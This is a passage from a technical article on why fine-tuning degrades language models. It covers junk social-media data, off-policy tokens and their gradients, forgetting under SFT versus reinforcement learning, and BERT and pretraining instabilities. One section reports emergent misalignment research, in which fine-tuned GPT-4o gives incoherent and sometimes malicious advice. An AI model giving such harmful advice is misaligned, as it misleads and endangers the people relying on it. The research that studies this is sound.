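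Reasoning can also get shorter after training on text that would not usually be considered junk. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) reports that the larger of its models produced chains of reasoning a tenth of their previous length after fine-tuning on scarce Cantonese reasoning data. Later training on pairs of better and worse answers recovered part of the lost benchmark performance.

### Popularity and length

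Xing and colleagues repeated the Llama-3 experiment with posts chosen by popularity alone or by length alone. Popular posts lowered ARC-Challenge accuracy by 16.6 points relative to posts with no engagement, while short posts lowered it by 10.0 points relative to long ones. On RULER, short posts lowered scores by 16.9 points and popular posts by 13.7. On AdvBench, short posts raised the risk score by 28.6 points and popular posts by 6.4. Popularity had the larger effect only on ARC-Challenge, the reasoning test, although the study's abstract calls it a better indicator of brain rot than length.

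The effect of length on RULER isn't surprising, because when every post has fewer than 30 tokens, text from hundreds of tokens earlier hardly ever helps to predict the next word, and the model gets little practice at using it. Short posts also made Llama-3 skip reasoning more often, but less than viral junk did. After training on posts chosen only for being short, it got 402 questions wrong, and 29.8 percent of those wrong answers contained no reasoning.

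Popularity's effect is harder to explain because the model receives only the text, not the number of likes. Popular posts must therefore differ in wording or subject. The viral junk contained more negative sentiment than the control posts (an average classifier score of 0.175 against 0.058), as well as more anger and more first-person pronouns. Its average toxicity was still only 0.052 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.031 for the control posts, so the experiment barely tested the effect of hostile comments. Repetition can't be the cause, since exact duplicates were less common among the viral posts (5.1 percent) than among the control posts (14.1 percent). Xing and colleagues regard the differences in tone as possible causes but have not tested them separately.

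### Attempts to undo the damage

The 5,000 Alpaca instruction examples in the standard recipe already repair much of the damage. Llama-3 scored 29.6 on RULER immediately after training on viral junk, compared with 80.7 after training on control posts. After the instruction examples, the scores rose to 71.8 and 90.9, so much of the initial damage was to the model's ability to follow instructions. On ARC-Challenge without reasoning, however, the instruction examples widened the gap between junk and control from 5.2 to 7.1 points.

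Xing and colleagues then tried reflection, which doesn't change the weights. They gave the model a list of faults in its answer and asked for a revision. When Llama-3 listed the faults itself, it skipped less reasoning but got more questions wrong than without reflection. Criticism from GPT-4o-mini worked better, and after six rounds Llama-3 skipped reasoning about as rarely as the baseline did. But that criticism also covered errors of fact and logic, so some of the improvement may have come from GPT-4o-mini's knowledge rather than abilities Llama-3 had kept.

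Further training only partly repaired the models. The researchers increased the instruction data from 5,000 to 50,000 examples, which contained 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk. They also tried continuing pretraining on up to 1.2 million tokens of control posts before instruction tuning, but this was less effective. The best repaired models still scored 17.3 points below the baseline on ARC-Challenge with reasoning and 9 points below it on RULER, and their AdvBench risk score was 17.4 points above it. Compared with the scores in the main results, this is a recovery of about 14 of the 23 points lost on RULER, but less than 3 of the 20 lost on ARC-Challenge.

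Xing and colleagues conclude that the model has deeply internalised the damage, which may be too strong. Training on control posts also left Llama-3 about 5 points below the baseline on ARC-Challenge, so part of the remaining gap isn't specific to junk. The extra training data also consisted of general instructions and tweets, which contain few worked examples of step-by-step reasoning. Such examples would be the natural thing to try on a model that has stopped reasoning.

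### How much of the loss comes from junk

Almost any further training changes a model, so a drop from the baseline doesn't prove that the posts caused it. The October 2026 version adds two comparisons for Llama-3-8B, with the same number of tokens and training recipe. One trains on C4, a collection of cleaned web pages, and the other on posts chosen at random from the Twitter/X data.

| Further training on | ARC-Challenge, no reasoning | ARC-Challenge, with reasoning | RULER | AdvBench risk |
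| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing (baseline) | 47.5 | 77.2 | 93.9 | 61.4 |
| Cleaned web pages | 45.2 | 66.6 | 90.3 | 75.2 |
| Long, ignored posts | 46.2 | 72.1 | 89.7 | 68.0 |
| Random posts | 42.3 | 66.8 | 76.4 | 83.1 |
| Viral junk | 41.6 | 57.2 | 71.0 | 88.8 |

Training on the web pages alone lowered the ARC-Challenge score with reasoning by 10.6 points, more than half of the 20 points lost with viral junk. Random posts did no more harm than the web pages on that test but much more on RULER, which fits the fact that about half of all posts in the collection have 30 tokens or fewer. So viral junk does seem to cause extra damage to reasoning, but roughly half as much as a comparison with the baseline suggests.

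Other studies of clean text give mixed results. In *Unfolding Scientific Papers into Multi-Turn Generation Trajectories for Continued Pre-Training* (2026), researchers continued pretraining a model on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and then fine-tuned it on reasoning examples. The model averaged 44.3 on five benchmarks, compared with 46.3 for one that was only fine-tuned. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) reports updating models on newer pages from the same collection without catastrophic forgetting. Those pages included duplicates from earlier web crawls, so the models had probably seen some of the text before. Junk may also matter less in the original pretraining, where *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found large models surprisingly robust to it.

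The long, ignored posts are an odd control, because only 1.3 percent of posts in the collection exceed 100 tokens. That makes them at least as unusual as the junk. The results also depend on which posts serve as the control. An earlier version of the study, submitted to ICLR 2026 as *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"!*, allowed control posts with a popularity of up to 500. Lowering that limit to zero reduced Llama-3's ARC-Challenge score after training on the control posts from 74.9 to 72.1, and its AdvBench risk from 77.6 to 68.0. The AdvBench risk after training on viral junk stayed at 88.8, so the apparent harm to safety grew from 11.2 to 20.8 points even though the junk posts were the same.

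The study's summary statistic is also hard to interpret. It describes the effects on reasoning and long texts as non-trivial, meaning that Hedges' $g$ is above 0.3. For a loss of accuracy, this measure has the form

$$g = c\,\frac{\bar{x}_{\text{control}}-\bar{x}_{\text{junk}}}{s}$$

where each $\bar{x}$ is an average over the four models, $s$ is the spread of scores between models, and $c$ is a correction for small samples. The control scores on ARC-Challenge with reasoning run from 38.1 for Qwen2.5-0.5B to 90.3 for Qwen3-4B, so $s$ depends mostly on which models the researchers happened to choose. Four models of similar ability could lose the same number of points and produce a much larger $g$.

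The more persuasive evidence is that all four models scored lower on both ARC-Challenge with reasoning and RULER after training on viral junk than after training on control posts. But four models from two families are a small sample, and some of the scores look noisy. On ARC's easier questions, Qwen3-4B scored 75.0 with no junk in its training data, 77.2 with 80 percent junk and 51.7 with 100 percent. No independent group seems to have published a replication or a formal rebuttal. Xing and colleagues warn that posts from other platforms may not have the same effect, and note that Reddit has threaded discussions and often longer posts.

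The learning rate mattered more than the choice of posts. At 1×10⁻⁴, ten times the usual rate, even training on the control posts cut Llama-3's RULER score to 40.3, and training on viral junk cut it to 11.6. Accuracy on ARC-Challenge without reasoning fell to 25.2 percent after the junk, about what guessing would give. This run is the most likely to have produced garbled or empty answers, but the scores don't show whether it did. At 1×10⁻⁶, RULER stayed at 87.6 after viral junk and 91.9 after control posts.

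At the usual learning rate, most of the damage appeared within a single pass through the posts. The model scored 72.3 on RULER after one pass through viral junk, compared with 91.7 for the control posts, and two more passes lowered the junk score by only 1.3 points. Slow memorisation of repeated examples is therefore an unlikely cause. The training loss started at 4.57, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 1 percent for each token, so Llama-3 would hardly ever have written this text itself. Xing and colleagues do not settle how popular posts cause the damage, but the unfamiliar wording could be part of the explanation.

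## The view that text unlike the model's own does the damage

A third view is that the damage comes from the wording of the comments, whereas the explanations so far attribute it to false, irrelevant or trivial content. Fine-tuning on a comment pushes the model towards someone else's choice of words, and the push is strongest where the model was least likely to choose those words itself. Researchers call such text off-policy and text that the model has just written on-policy, terms from reinforcement learning, where a model's policy is the way it currently behaves. If this view is right, fine-tuning on a correct and friendly answer from a stranger can garble a model's output more than fine-tuning on a false answer that the model wrote itself.

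### Why unlikely tokens pull hardest

In its last step, a model gives every token $k$ in its vocabulary a score $z_k$, known as a logit. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If the target token is $y$, its cross-entropy loss is

$$\ell = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

The derivative with respect to $z_k$ shows how training pushes each score. The first term contributes $-1$ if $k$ is the target and 0 otherwise. The second contributes $e^{z_k}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$, which is $p_k$ again. Together they give

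$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_k} = p_k - \mathbf{1}[k=y]$$

The gradient on the logits is therefore the predicted distribution minus the target, where the target is a list with a 1 for the token $y$ and a 0 for every other token. *Distribution-Aligned Decoding for Efficient LLM Task Adaptation* (2025) derives the same result. A training step moves against the gradient, so it raises the score of $y$ in proportion to $1-p_y$ and lowers every other token's score in proportion to that token's own probability.

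The joke from the baking thread, "sir this is a nail salon", plays on the internet meme "Sir, this is a Wendy's". After "sir this is a", a model that knows the meme might give "Wendy" a probability of 0.95 and "nail" only 0.001. The table compares that case with two others.

| Model's prediction | Probability of target | Other probabilities | Loss | Norm of logit gradient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
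| Expects the target | 0.9 | 0.1 on one rival | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Sure of another token | 0.001 | 0.95 on one rival, 0.049 scattered | 6.9 | 1.38 |
| Unsure | 0.001 | 0.999 spread evenly over 999 tokens | 6.9 | 1.00 |

The first norm is $\sqrt{0.1^2+0.1^2}$, and the second is almost exactly $\sqrt{0.999^2+0.95^2}$. The norm for "nail" is about ten times as large as that for a token the model expected.

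The pull can't exceed $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, however unlikely the token is. A token with a probability of one in a million has twice the loss of one at 0.001 but pulls no harder in any single step. The pull is also only 38 percent stronger when the model is sure of a rival token than when it is unsure. Being sure has a much larger effect on how far the scores must move before the model would choose the target. In the unsure case, the slightest rise in the target's score is enough. In the "Wendy" case, training has to close a gap of $\ln(0.95/0.001)$, or about 6.9, between the two scores.

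Training can't adjust one score in isolation, because each score depends on weights that the model also uses for other text. For the last weight matrix, the gradient is $(p-e_y)h^{\top}$, where $e_y$ is the target list and $h$ holds the model's internal values at that point, so the weight gradient grows in proportion to the logit gradient. The relationship is looser in earlier layers, and the gradients of different tokens can partly cancel. AdamW also rescales gradients, so a gradient ten times as large may not change the weights ten times as much.

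Even so, a minority of tokens can provide most of the training signal. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) reports that about 55 percent of the tokens in one set of reasoning examples had a loss below 0.1 before training, and that the high-loss tokens influenced the updates most.

### GPT-4o fine-tuned on human-written text

The most direct evidence for this view comes from an appendix to *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. The study is mainly about emergent misalignment, broad bad behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. GPT-4o generated most of the study's bad examples. For the appendix, the OpenAI researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on human-written text, including three kinds that each had a good and a bad version.

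| Kind of text | Bad version | Good version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Functions from public code | 6,000 with security flaws | 6,000 secure |
| Public answers to maths questions | 5,039 of low quality | 3,516 of high quality |
| Public questions and answers on many subjects | 1,876 that were broken or violated content policy | 6,000 harmless |

They also used four harmless sets of 5,000 or 6,000 examples each: OpenAI's human-written maths, programming problems, Python functions and C# functions. Several of the code sets had no prompts, so GPT-4o wrote them.

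Incoherent answers appeared after 5 to 10 steps of full fine-tuning. Changing the batch size or learning rate changed how soon this happened, but not the overall pattern. The models that became incoherent also started to look malicious. The line that the researchers fitted to their results was

$$\text{misalignment} = 0.49 \times \text{incoherence} - 0.82$$

with both scores in percent, so a model with 20 percent incoherent answers would have about 9 percent misaligned ones. When the researchers kept only versions of the models below their incoherence limits, misalignment was under 1 percent for every dataset. They suspect that something makes the models write "garbled and spicy" answers, a few of which are nasty and readable enough for the judge to count as misaligned. One model, trained on harmless programming functions, advised someone with a trespassing neighbour to urinate on their own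 lawn every morning "to assert dominance".

Bad datasets produced only slightly more misalignment than their good counterparts, and not consistently. Differences in incoherence make even that comparison hard to interpret. A "toxic persona" feature inside the model was strongly active after training on synthetic bad advice, but not very active after training on these datasets.

To create synthetic data, the researchers had GPT-4o write 6,000 wrong answers in each of several subjects, such as health, law and car maintenance. Models fine-tuned on these answers gave harmful advice on unrelated subjects but remained largely coherent. With synthetic data, the researchers saw significant incoherence only in code models that they had trained for too long and in some models trained on obviously wrong answers, which occasionally said absurd things. GPT-4o therefore mostly stayed fluent after training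 on false text in its own words, but could become incoherent after training on harmless text in other people's words. This is the opposite of what we would expect if false replies did the damage. However, the two kinds of data also differ in subject and format, so this isn't a controlled comparison.

Some of the incoherence after training on code may also be simple imitation, because the score counts off-topic answers as incoherent. In one example from the study, a model answered a question about hangovers with a Python function.

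### What happened when GPT-4o rewrote the data

To test whether the wording was responsible, the researchers asked GPT-4o to minimally rewrite the answers in four datasets. Many of the changes were hard to notice at a glance. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on the original and rewritten versions and compared the results, shown here in percent.

| Dataset | Incoherence, human-written | Incoherence, rewritten | Misalignment, human-written | Misalignment, rewritten |
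| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C# functions | 8.1 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Secure functions | 6.0 | 2.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| One set of maths answers | 1.8 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Another set of maths answers | 27.4 | 24.7 | 7.4 | 6.8 |

Rewriting removed about 60 percent of the incoherence for the two code datasets, but only a tenth for the worst dataset. Minimal rewrites may have left most of that dataset's unlikely tokens in place, or something other than the wording may have caused most of the damage. The comparison doesn't measure how probable each version was under GPT-4o, which would be the obvious way to find out.

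The other set of maths answers is also a problem for the view, because people wrote it and it did almost no harm. Human authorship alone therefore can't be enough to garble a model. Those answers may have been fairly predictable to GPT-4o, but checking this would also require the missing probabilities.

Although 27.4 percent of the answers were incoherent, most of the output was readable, so this wasn't collapse in the strict sense. The researchers usually stopped incoherent runs early, so longer training might have increased the incoherence.

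The researchers conclude that incoherence "may be somewhat related to training on off-policy datasets". They suspect the effect that Xiang and colleagues reported in 2025, in which models trained with reinforcement learning performed poorly after later SFT on off-policy text. If that is the cause, a model that had never been through reinforcement learning might tolerate the same data better. They also don't rule out that more clearly malicious human text could cause real emergent misalignment.

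### Tokens that contradict a confident prediction

Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, argue that one kind of unlikely token does most of the harm. They distinguish the probability of the target from the model's entropy, which measures how uncertain it is about the next token:

$$H_t = -\sum_{v} P_t(v)\log P_t(v)$$

Here $P_t(v)$ is the probability of token $v$ at position $t$. The entropy is close to zero when one token has nearly all the probability and high when the probability is spread over many tokens. A confident conflict is a token with low probability at a position with low entropy, like "nail" where the model gives "Wendy" most of the probability. Diao and colleagues found a cluster of these in ordinary SFT data but not in text that the model had written. This makes sense because a model rarely generates a token with a probability of 0.001.

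In a pilot experiment, they left out of the loss all tokens that ranked in the lowest 15 percent for both probability and entropy. This nearly eliminated the drop in general ability that SFT otherwise caused. They then replaced the cut-off with a gradual weighting, which they call Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning (EAFT):

$$L_{\text{EAFT}} = -\sum_{t}\tilde H_t \,\log P_\theta(y_t\mid x, y_{<t}), \qquad \tilde H_t = \frac{H_t^{\text{top-20}}}{\ln 20}$$

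The weight $\tilde H_t$ is the entropy over the 20 most likely tokens, divided by its largest possible value. Suppose the remaining 0.05 of probability in the "Wendy" case is split evenly among 50 tokens, including "nail". After rescaling the top 20 probabilities to add up to 1, the weight is about 0.05, so the pull of "nail" falls from 1.38 to about 0.07. In the unsure case from the earlier table, the weight is 1 and the pull doesn't change. The weight doesn't depend on the target, so EAFT also reduces the pull of tokens the model confidently gets right.

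The next table shows average scores out of 100. The general tests cover knowledge, instruction following and the meaning of pronouns in Chinese.

| Model and training subject | General: original | General: SFT | General: EAFT | Subject: original | Subject: SFT | Subject: EAFT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, maths | 81.1 | 76.5 | 80.1 | 68.3 | 69.4 | 69.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, maths | 84.8 | 81.6 | 83.7 | 43.8 | 66.5 | 65.5 |
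| GLM4-9B, maths | 76.6 | 70.6 | 72.7 | 34.5 | 40.1 | 39.4 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, medicine | 86.1 | 81.3 | 84.5 | 72.6 | 73.6 | 73.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, tool use | 81.1 | 74.8 | 77.5 | 60.5 | 61.4 | 60.8 |

EAFT prevented between a third and four fifths of the loss in general accuracy and lost at most 1 point on the training subject. The maths examples were answers from a much larger Qwen model, and Diao and colleagues kept only the correct ones, so false or hostile content can't explain the damage from SFT. But the tests measured accuracy and didn't check for garbled output.

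Their explanation for the harm is less convincing than their results. They attribute it to the very large gradients produced when a confident model is trained on a conflicting target. But as the example above showed, if the target is equally unlikely in both cases, the gradient on the logits is at most about 40 percent larger when the model is confident in another token than when it is unsure. A better explanation seems to be how far the logits must move to reverse a strong preference.

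*Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) tested EAFT separately and found less benefit. On three Qwen models fine-tuned for maths, EAFT scored 14.4, 22.7 and 19.8, compared with 15.5, 21.9 and 20.0 for ordinary LoRA training. It improved general scores by about 1 point at most. However, ordinary training had already raised all three models' general scores above their starting points, so there was little forgetting for EAFT to prevent.

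### Forgetting less by training on the model's own answers

If unfamiliar wording is harmful, training a model on its own answers should do less damage. Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning*, using LoRA on programming exercises and competition maths. They trained models on human solutions, on the model's rephrasing of those solutions, or on the model's own correct solutions. For Llama 3 8B, the average perplexity of the programming solutions was 4.83 for the human versions, 1.69 for the rephrased versions and 1.16 for the model's own.

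A fourth version used the human solutions but computed the loss only on tokens with a perplexity of 2.5 or less, which means a probability of at least 0.4. This excluded about 20 to 24 percent of tokens. The table shows the average percentage change in scores on tasks the models were not trained for.

| Model and training task | Human solutions | Rephrased | Model's own | Human, unlikely tokens left out |
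| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 2B, programming | −38.2 | −3.2 | −8.1 | +0.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B, maths | −36.7 | −14.1 | −1.7 | −2.9 |
| Llama 3 8B, programming | −34.7 | −5.3 | +3.1 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, maths | −14.1 | −1.1 | +0.3 | −0.3 |

The last column is the most informative because the model received the same text as in the first and only the loss was different. The unlikely tokens must therefore have caused nearly all the forgetting. They could even make the model worse at the task it was supposed to learn. Training on the human programming solutions made Gemma 22 percent worse at programming. Leaving out the unlikely tokens brought that change to zero, so in this run Gemma may have kept its other abilities partly because it had learned very little. It did learn in maths, where its score rose by 7.8 percent.

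A single surprising text can also affect answers to other questions. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (Sun, Aksitov and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Google DeepMind inserted 1,320 short texts into training, one per run. After training on a text that associated joy with the colour vermilion, PaLM 2 wrote that polluted water is often a muddy brown "but it can also be vermilion". The best predictor of this spillover was the keyword's probability before training. Spillover occurred when that probability was below about one in a thousand, with very little above that threshold. Three exposures to a text were enough to produce this pattern, even with 20 training steps between them.

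Sun and colleagues then reworded the texts that had spilled over most to make the keyword less surprising. The median spillover fell by 75 percent in PaLM 2 and by 50 percent in Gemma and Llama, which suggests that the surprise helped cause it. They couldn't explain the mechanism. One possibility is that surprising texts need larger changes to the model, in which case spillover should grow as the model memorises the text. It did in PaLM 2, but not in Gemma or Llama. The spillover produced fluent, wrong answers rather than garbled ones.

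Reinforcement learning offers another test, because the model trains on answers it has just written. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) compared SFT on correct answers from the much larger Llama-3.3-70B with reinforcement learning that rewarded the model's own correct answers. The results for Llama-3.1-8B, in percentage points, were as follows.

| Training task | SFT: gain on task | SFT: drop elsewhere | Reinforcement learning: gain on task | Reinforcement learning: drop elsewhere |
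| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction following | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

Qwen2.5-7B showed the same pattern, with drops of 5.6 to 29.2 points after SFT and at most 0.2 after reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues tested two other possible explanations for the difference. Removing the penalty for moving away from the original model had little effect in most cases, and a simpler algorithm without the main method's reward scaling also caused much less forgetting than SFT. They conclude that the source of the text matters most.

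Their theoretical explanation starts from two ways of measuring how far the model $\pi$ is from an ideal model $\pi^*$. SFT minimises the first, and reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting minimises the second:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\Vert\pi)=\sum_y \pi^*(y)\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi(y)}, \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\Vert\pi^*)=\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi^*(y)}$$

The first measure is large if the model gives low probability to anything the ideal model would write, so SFT has to spread probability over all of it. The second is large if the model writes things the ideal model wouldn't, so reinforcement learning can concentrate on good answers the model can already produce. Chen and colleagues simulated this with two bell curves, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. By the time the model had learned the new task, training with the first measure had reduced its overlap with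 the old curve by 0.12, while training with the second had left the old curve largely intact. When the model had only one curve, the first measure did less damage, reducing the overlap by 0.64 compared with 0.70 for the second. The explanation therefore depends on language models resembling the two-curve version, which is plausible but can't be established by the simulation.

They also trained each model on correct answers that it had written before training began, and it still forgot a lot. Forgetting became mild or disappeared only when the model wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the data. This complicates the view, because the earlier answers caused forgetting even though they were highly probable at the outset. Training changes the model, so those answers gradually become off-policy, but they should remain much more probable under the model than comments written by other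 people.

Wu and colleagues found much less forgetting with answers written in advance. The learning rate may explain some of the disagreement with Chen and colleagues, who used 1×10⁻⁴ by default. At 1×10⁻⁵, their models forgot less but didn't learn the task as well. They also suggest that a model's own text is safer to learn from than internet content, but their off-policy text came from another language model, not from the internet.

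### Surprising text is also what a model has to learn from

Unlikely tokens can't be harmful in themselves, because every token is about equally unlikely at the start of pretraining, and models still learn to write from human text. Fine-tuning differs because the model already has abilities to lose, and a small dataset does little to maintain them.

Li, He and colleagues point out that a low-probability token can be an error or something worth knowing. In the baking thread, suppose the model confidently predicts that a starter smelling of nail polish remover is dead. The good answer, "It's starving, not dead", then contains a confident conflict at the very point the model most needs to learn. Diao and colleagues acknowledge that EAFT would suppress such corrections and preserve the model's confident errors. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* found that the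 most frequent words among the highest-loss tenth of tokens were those marking a turn in the reasoning, not the details of a calculation.

Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *InfoSFT*, object that methods which play down unlikely tokens often suppress the new behaviour that fine-tuning is meant to teach. They propose giving the most weight to tokens of middling probability. For a token with probability $q$, the weight is

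$$w(q)=q\left[\log\frac{0.93}{0.07}-\log\frac{q}{1-q}\right]_+$$

where $[\cdot]_+$ replaces negative values with zero. The weight is about 1.3 at its peak, near $q=0.57$, but still 0.48 at $q=0.1$. At $q=0.001$ it is only 0.009, so even this method almost ignores a token like "nail". The disagreement is about moderately unlikely words.

Which tokens should get less weight in training also depends on the model. *Beyond Log Likelihood* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) compared training objectives on eight models and found that giving unlikely tokens less weight helped where the model was already strong at the task, while the ordinary loss worked best where it was weak. This is presumably because a low probability from a strong model is better evidence that something is wrong with the text.

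Most of this evidence concerns forgetting, and a model can forget a lot while still writing clear sentences. One possible link between forgetting and garbled output is that training on unlikely tokens makes the model less certain everywhere. When the model confidently predicts one token and the training text contains another, training lowers the predicted token's score. If that change carries over to other text, the model will more often pick a word that doesn't fit. If each token had an extra 1 percent chance of being wrong, about 63 percent of 100-token answers would contain at least one such error.

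*Probability-Entropy Calibration* (2026) provides limited support for this view. After fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several methods, the researchers measured its entropy while it solved competition problems. Entropy was highest after training with a method that puts extra weight on tokens the model currently gets wrong. Ordinary SFT and EAFT raised it only mildly. The measurement doesn't show whether the extra uncertainty made the answers less readable.

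Unfamiliar wording explains the speed of the damage to GPT-4o better than false content does. An unlikely token produces a near-maximal gradient at the model's output from the first training step, whereas a model needs repeated exposure to memorise scattered errors. But unfamiliar wording can't be sufficient to cause collapse, because the Twitter/X posts that Xing and colleagues used were also very unlikely under Llama-3, and training on them reduced the model to guessing only when the learning rate was ten times higher than usual.

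## The view that the training procedure fails and the data only expose it

A fourth view is that the training run was faulty from the start, and that the strange comments only exposed a fault that more ordinary data would have hidden. The main clue is Llama-3's sensitivity to the learning rate. There is also some historical support for this view, because fine-tuning used to fail regularly on clean data.

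### How BERT failed on clean data

Around 2019, people who fine-tuned BERT often repeated a run with several random seeds and kept the best model. The seed changed only the order of the examples and the starting weights of a newly added output layer. Some runs learned the task while others did no better than guessing, even though all of them used the same data from standard research benchmarks.

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning*, traced much of the trouble to a step missing from the optimizer. Adam, the method on which AdamW is based, keeps two running averages for each weight, one of its gradient $g$ and one of the squared gradient:

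$$m_t=\beta_1 m_{t-1}+(1-\beta_1)\,g_t,\qquad v_t=\beta_2 v_{t-1}+(1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2$$

The usual settings are $\beta_1=0.9$ and $\beta_2=0.999$. Both averages start at zero and are therefore too small at first, so Adam scales them up before using them:

$$\hat m_t=\frac{m_t}{1-\beta_1^t},\qquad \hat v_t=\frac{v_t}{1-\beta_2^t},\qquad \theta_t=\theta_{t-1}-\eta\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon}$$

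Here $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The version of Adam released with BERT left out this bias correction, and several popular libraries copied that version. The omission makes updates too large, because $v$ is in the denominator and takes much longer than $m$ to reach its proper size. A weight moves 3.2 times as far as it should at the first step, 6.6 times at the peak around step 12, 3.2 times at step 100 and 1.3 times at step 1,000.

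One benchmark, RTE, has about 2,500 training examples that test whether one sentence follows from another. Three passes in batches of 32 take roughly 230 steps, so every update in the run was too large. The recipe included a warmup over the first tenth of training, but when the learning rate reached its intended peak of 2×10⁻⁵, at about step 23, the missing correction made it act like 1.2×10⁻⁴. Across 50 seeds, 48 percent of the runs scored below 55 percent, close to random guessing. Restoring the correction made results far more consistent on all four small datasets that Zhang and colleagues tested. It made no difference on a large dataset, where most of the training took place after the averages had settled.

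Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020) examined the failed runs in *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT*. The training loss stayed near 0.69, the loss of a model that gives two possible answers equal probability, so BERT hadn't learned even its training examples. Only the top layers received gradients of a useful size. The gradients in the lower layers almost vanished, and by the end of training they were nearly 100 times smaller than in a successful run.

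At the time, people usually blamed these failures on small datasets or on BERT forgetting its pretraining. The failed models had become worse at predicting Wikipedia text, but resetting about 10 of the 24 layers to their original weights often restored that ability. These models hadn't learned the new task either, so learning it can't have displaced the old knowledge. Mosbach and colleagues conclude that the failed optimization caused the forgetting. To test the effect of dataset size, they cut three datasets to 1,000 examples. Failures became much more common with three passes through the smaller sets, but almost disappeared when BERT trained for as many steps as on the full data.

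Their remedy was to restore the bias correction, keep the learning rate at 2×10⁻⁵ and make 20 passes over the data instead of three. The table shows results from 25 runs of each recipe.

| Dataset and measure | Old recipe: average | Old recipe: standard deviation | New recipe: average | New recipe: standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RTE, accuracy | 50.9 | 4.5 | 67.3 | 2.7 |
| MRPC (paraphrases), F1 | 84.0 | 3.9 | 90.3 | 0.8 |
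| CoLA (grammaticality), correlation | 45.6 | 25.6 | 62.1 | 1.8 |

The best CoLA run scored 64.6 under the old recipe and 65.3 under the new one, so the data were already good enough. Zhang and colleagues found that resetting BERT's top layers to random values before fine-tuning also helped. With 1,000 training examples from one dataset, the reset raised average accuracy after three passes from 52.2 to 66.4 percent. Longer training without the reset reached 67.5 percent, so the two remedies partly fix the same problem.

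Much of this no longer applies. One of the libraries that had copied the faulty optimizer switched to the corrected version in July 2019, and the version of AdamW in PyTorch, a widely used training library, includes the correction. Chat models don't need a new output layer with random weights. The BERT failures showed up as low accuracy on labelling tasks, not as garbled text.

Short runs still depend heavily on their first few updates. Even with bias correction, $\hat m_1/\sqrt{\hat v_1}$ is always 1 or −1, so the first update moves nearly every weight by the full learning rate, however small its gradient, and the data determine only the direction. Warmup keeps these early updates small, but a warmup of 1 percent lasts just one step in a run of 94.

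### Loss spikes and bad batches

A similar argument in pretraining is about whether loss spikes are caused by the batches just before them. *COPUS* (2026) recounts that the Google researchers who trained PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters, saw about 20 spikes. Each time, they went back to a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from about 100 steps earlier and skipped the batch that had triggered the spike. This worked, so the batches seem to have played a part, but they were apparently not enough to cause spikes on their own. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues, 2026) notes that the same researchers saw no spikes when they replayed those batches from other checkpoints.

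The best evidence that particular kinds of text destabilize training comes from *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, by Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025) at the Allen Institute for AI. They examined the batches at which an earlier model had spiked and found many long runs of the same short string of tokens. They removed every document in which a string of 1 to 13 tokens repeated 32 times or more, and excluded any remaining repeats from the loss. Spikes in the gradient norm became much rarer but didn't stop. Scraped comments probably contain plenty of such text, such as "lol" typed 40 times.

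However, the same sequence could cause a spike in a large model but not in a small one, or in one data order but not after reshuffling. Such sequences also appeared in batches that caused no spike. Walsh and colleagues set up a test that produced spikes quickly, mainly by shortening the warmup. In that test, changing the model's starting weights eliminated the loss spikes and cut the share of steps with extreme gradient norms from 0.40 to 0.03 percent. Repeated strings therefore seem able to trigger a spike only in a model that is already close to spiking.

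The lag in Adam's averages could help bring a model close to collapse. *K2-V2* (2025), a report on a 70-billion-parameter model, attributes spikes partly to this lag and partly to aggressive learning-rate schedules. If the gradient of one weight has been steady and then becomes ten times as large for ten steps, the average gradient $m$ grows to 6.9 times its old value, but $\sqrt{v}$, which Adam divides it by, grows to only 1.4 times. The update is then almost five times its normal size. A run of comments unlike anything earlier in the training could have this effect.

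The timing of spikes also suggests that the learning rate matters. In the *K2-V2* run, where the rate gradually decayed, the vast majority of spikes occurred in the first 40 percent of training. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a later report on K2 models, describes six runs that held the rate at its peak and a seventh in which it decayed. The first 40 percent of training contained 43 to 67 percent of the spikes in the six runs and 91 percent in the seventh.

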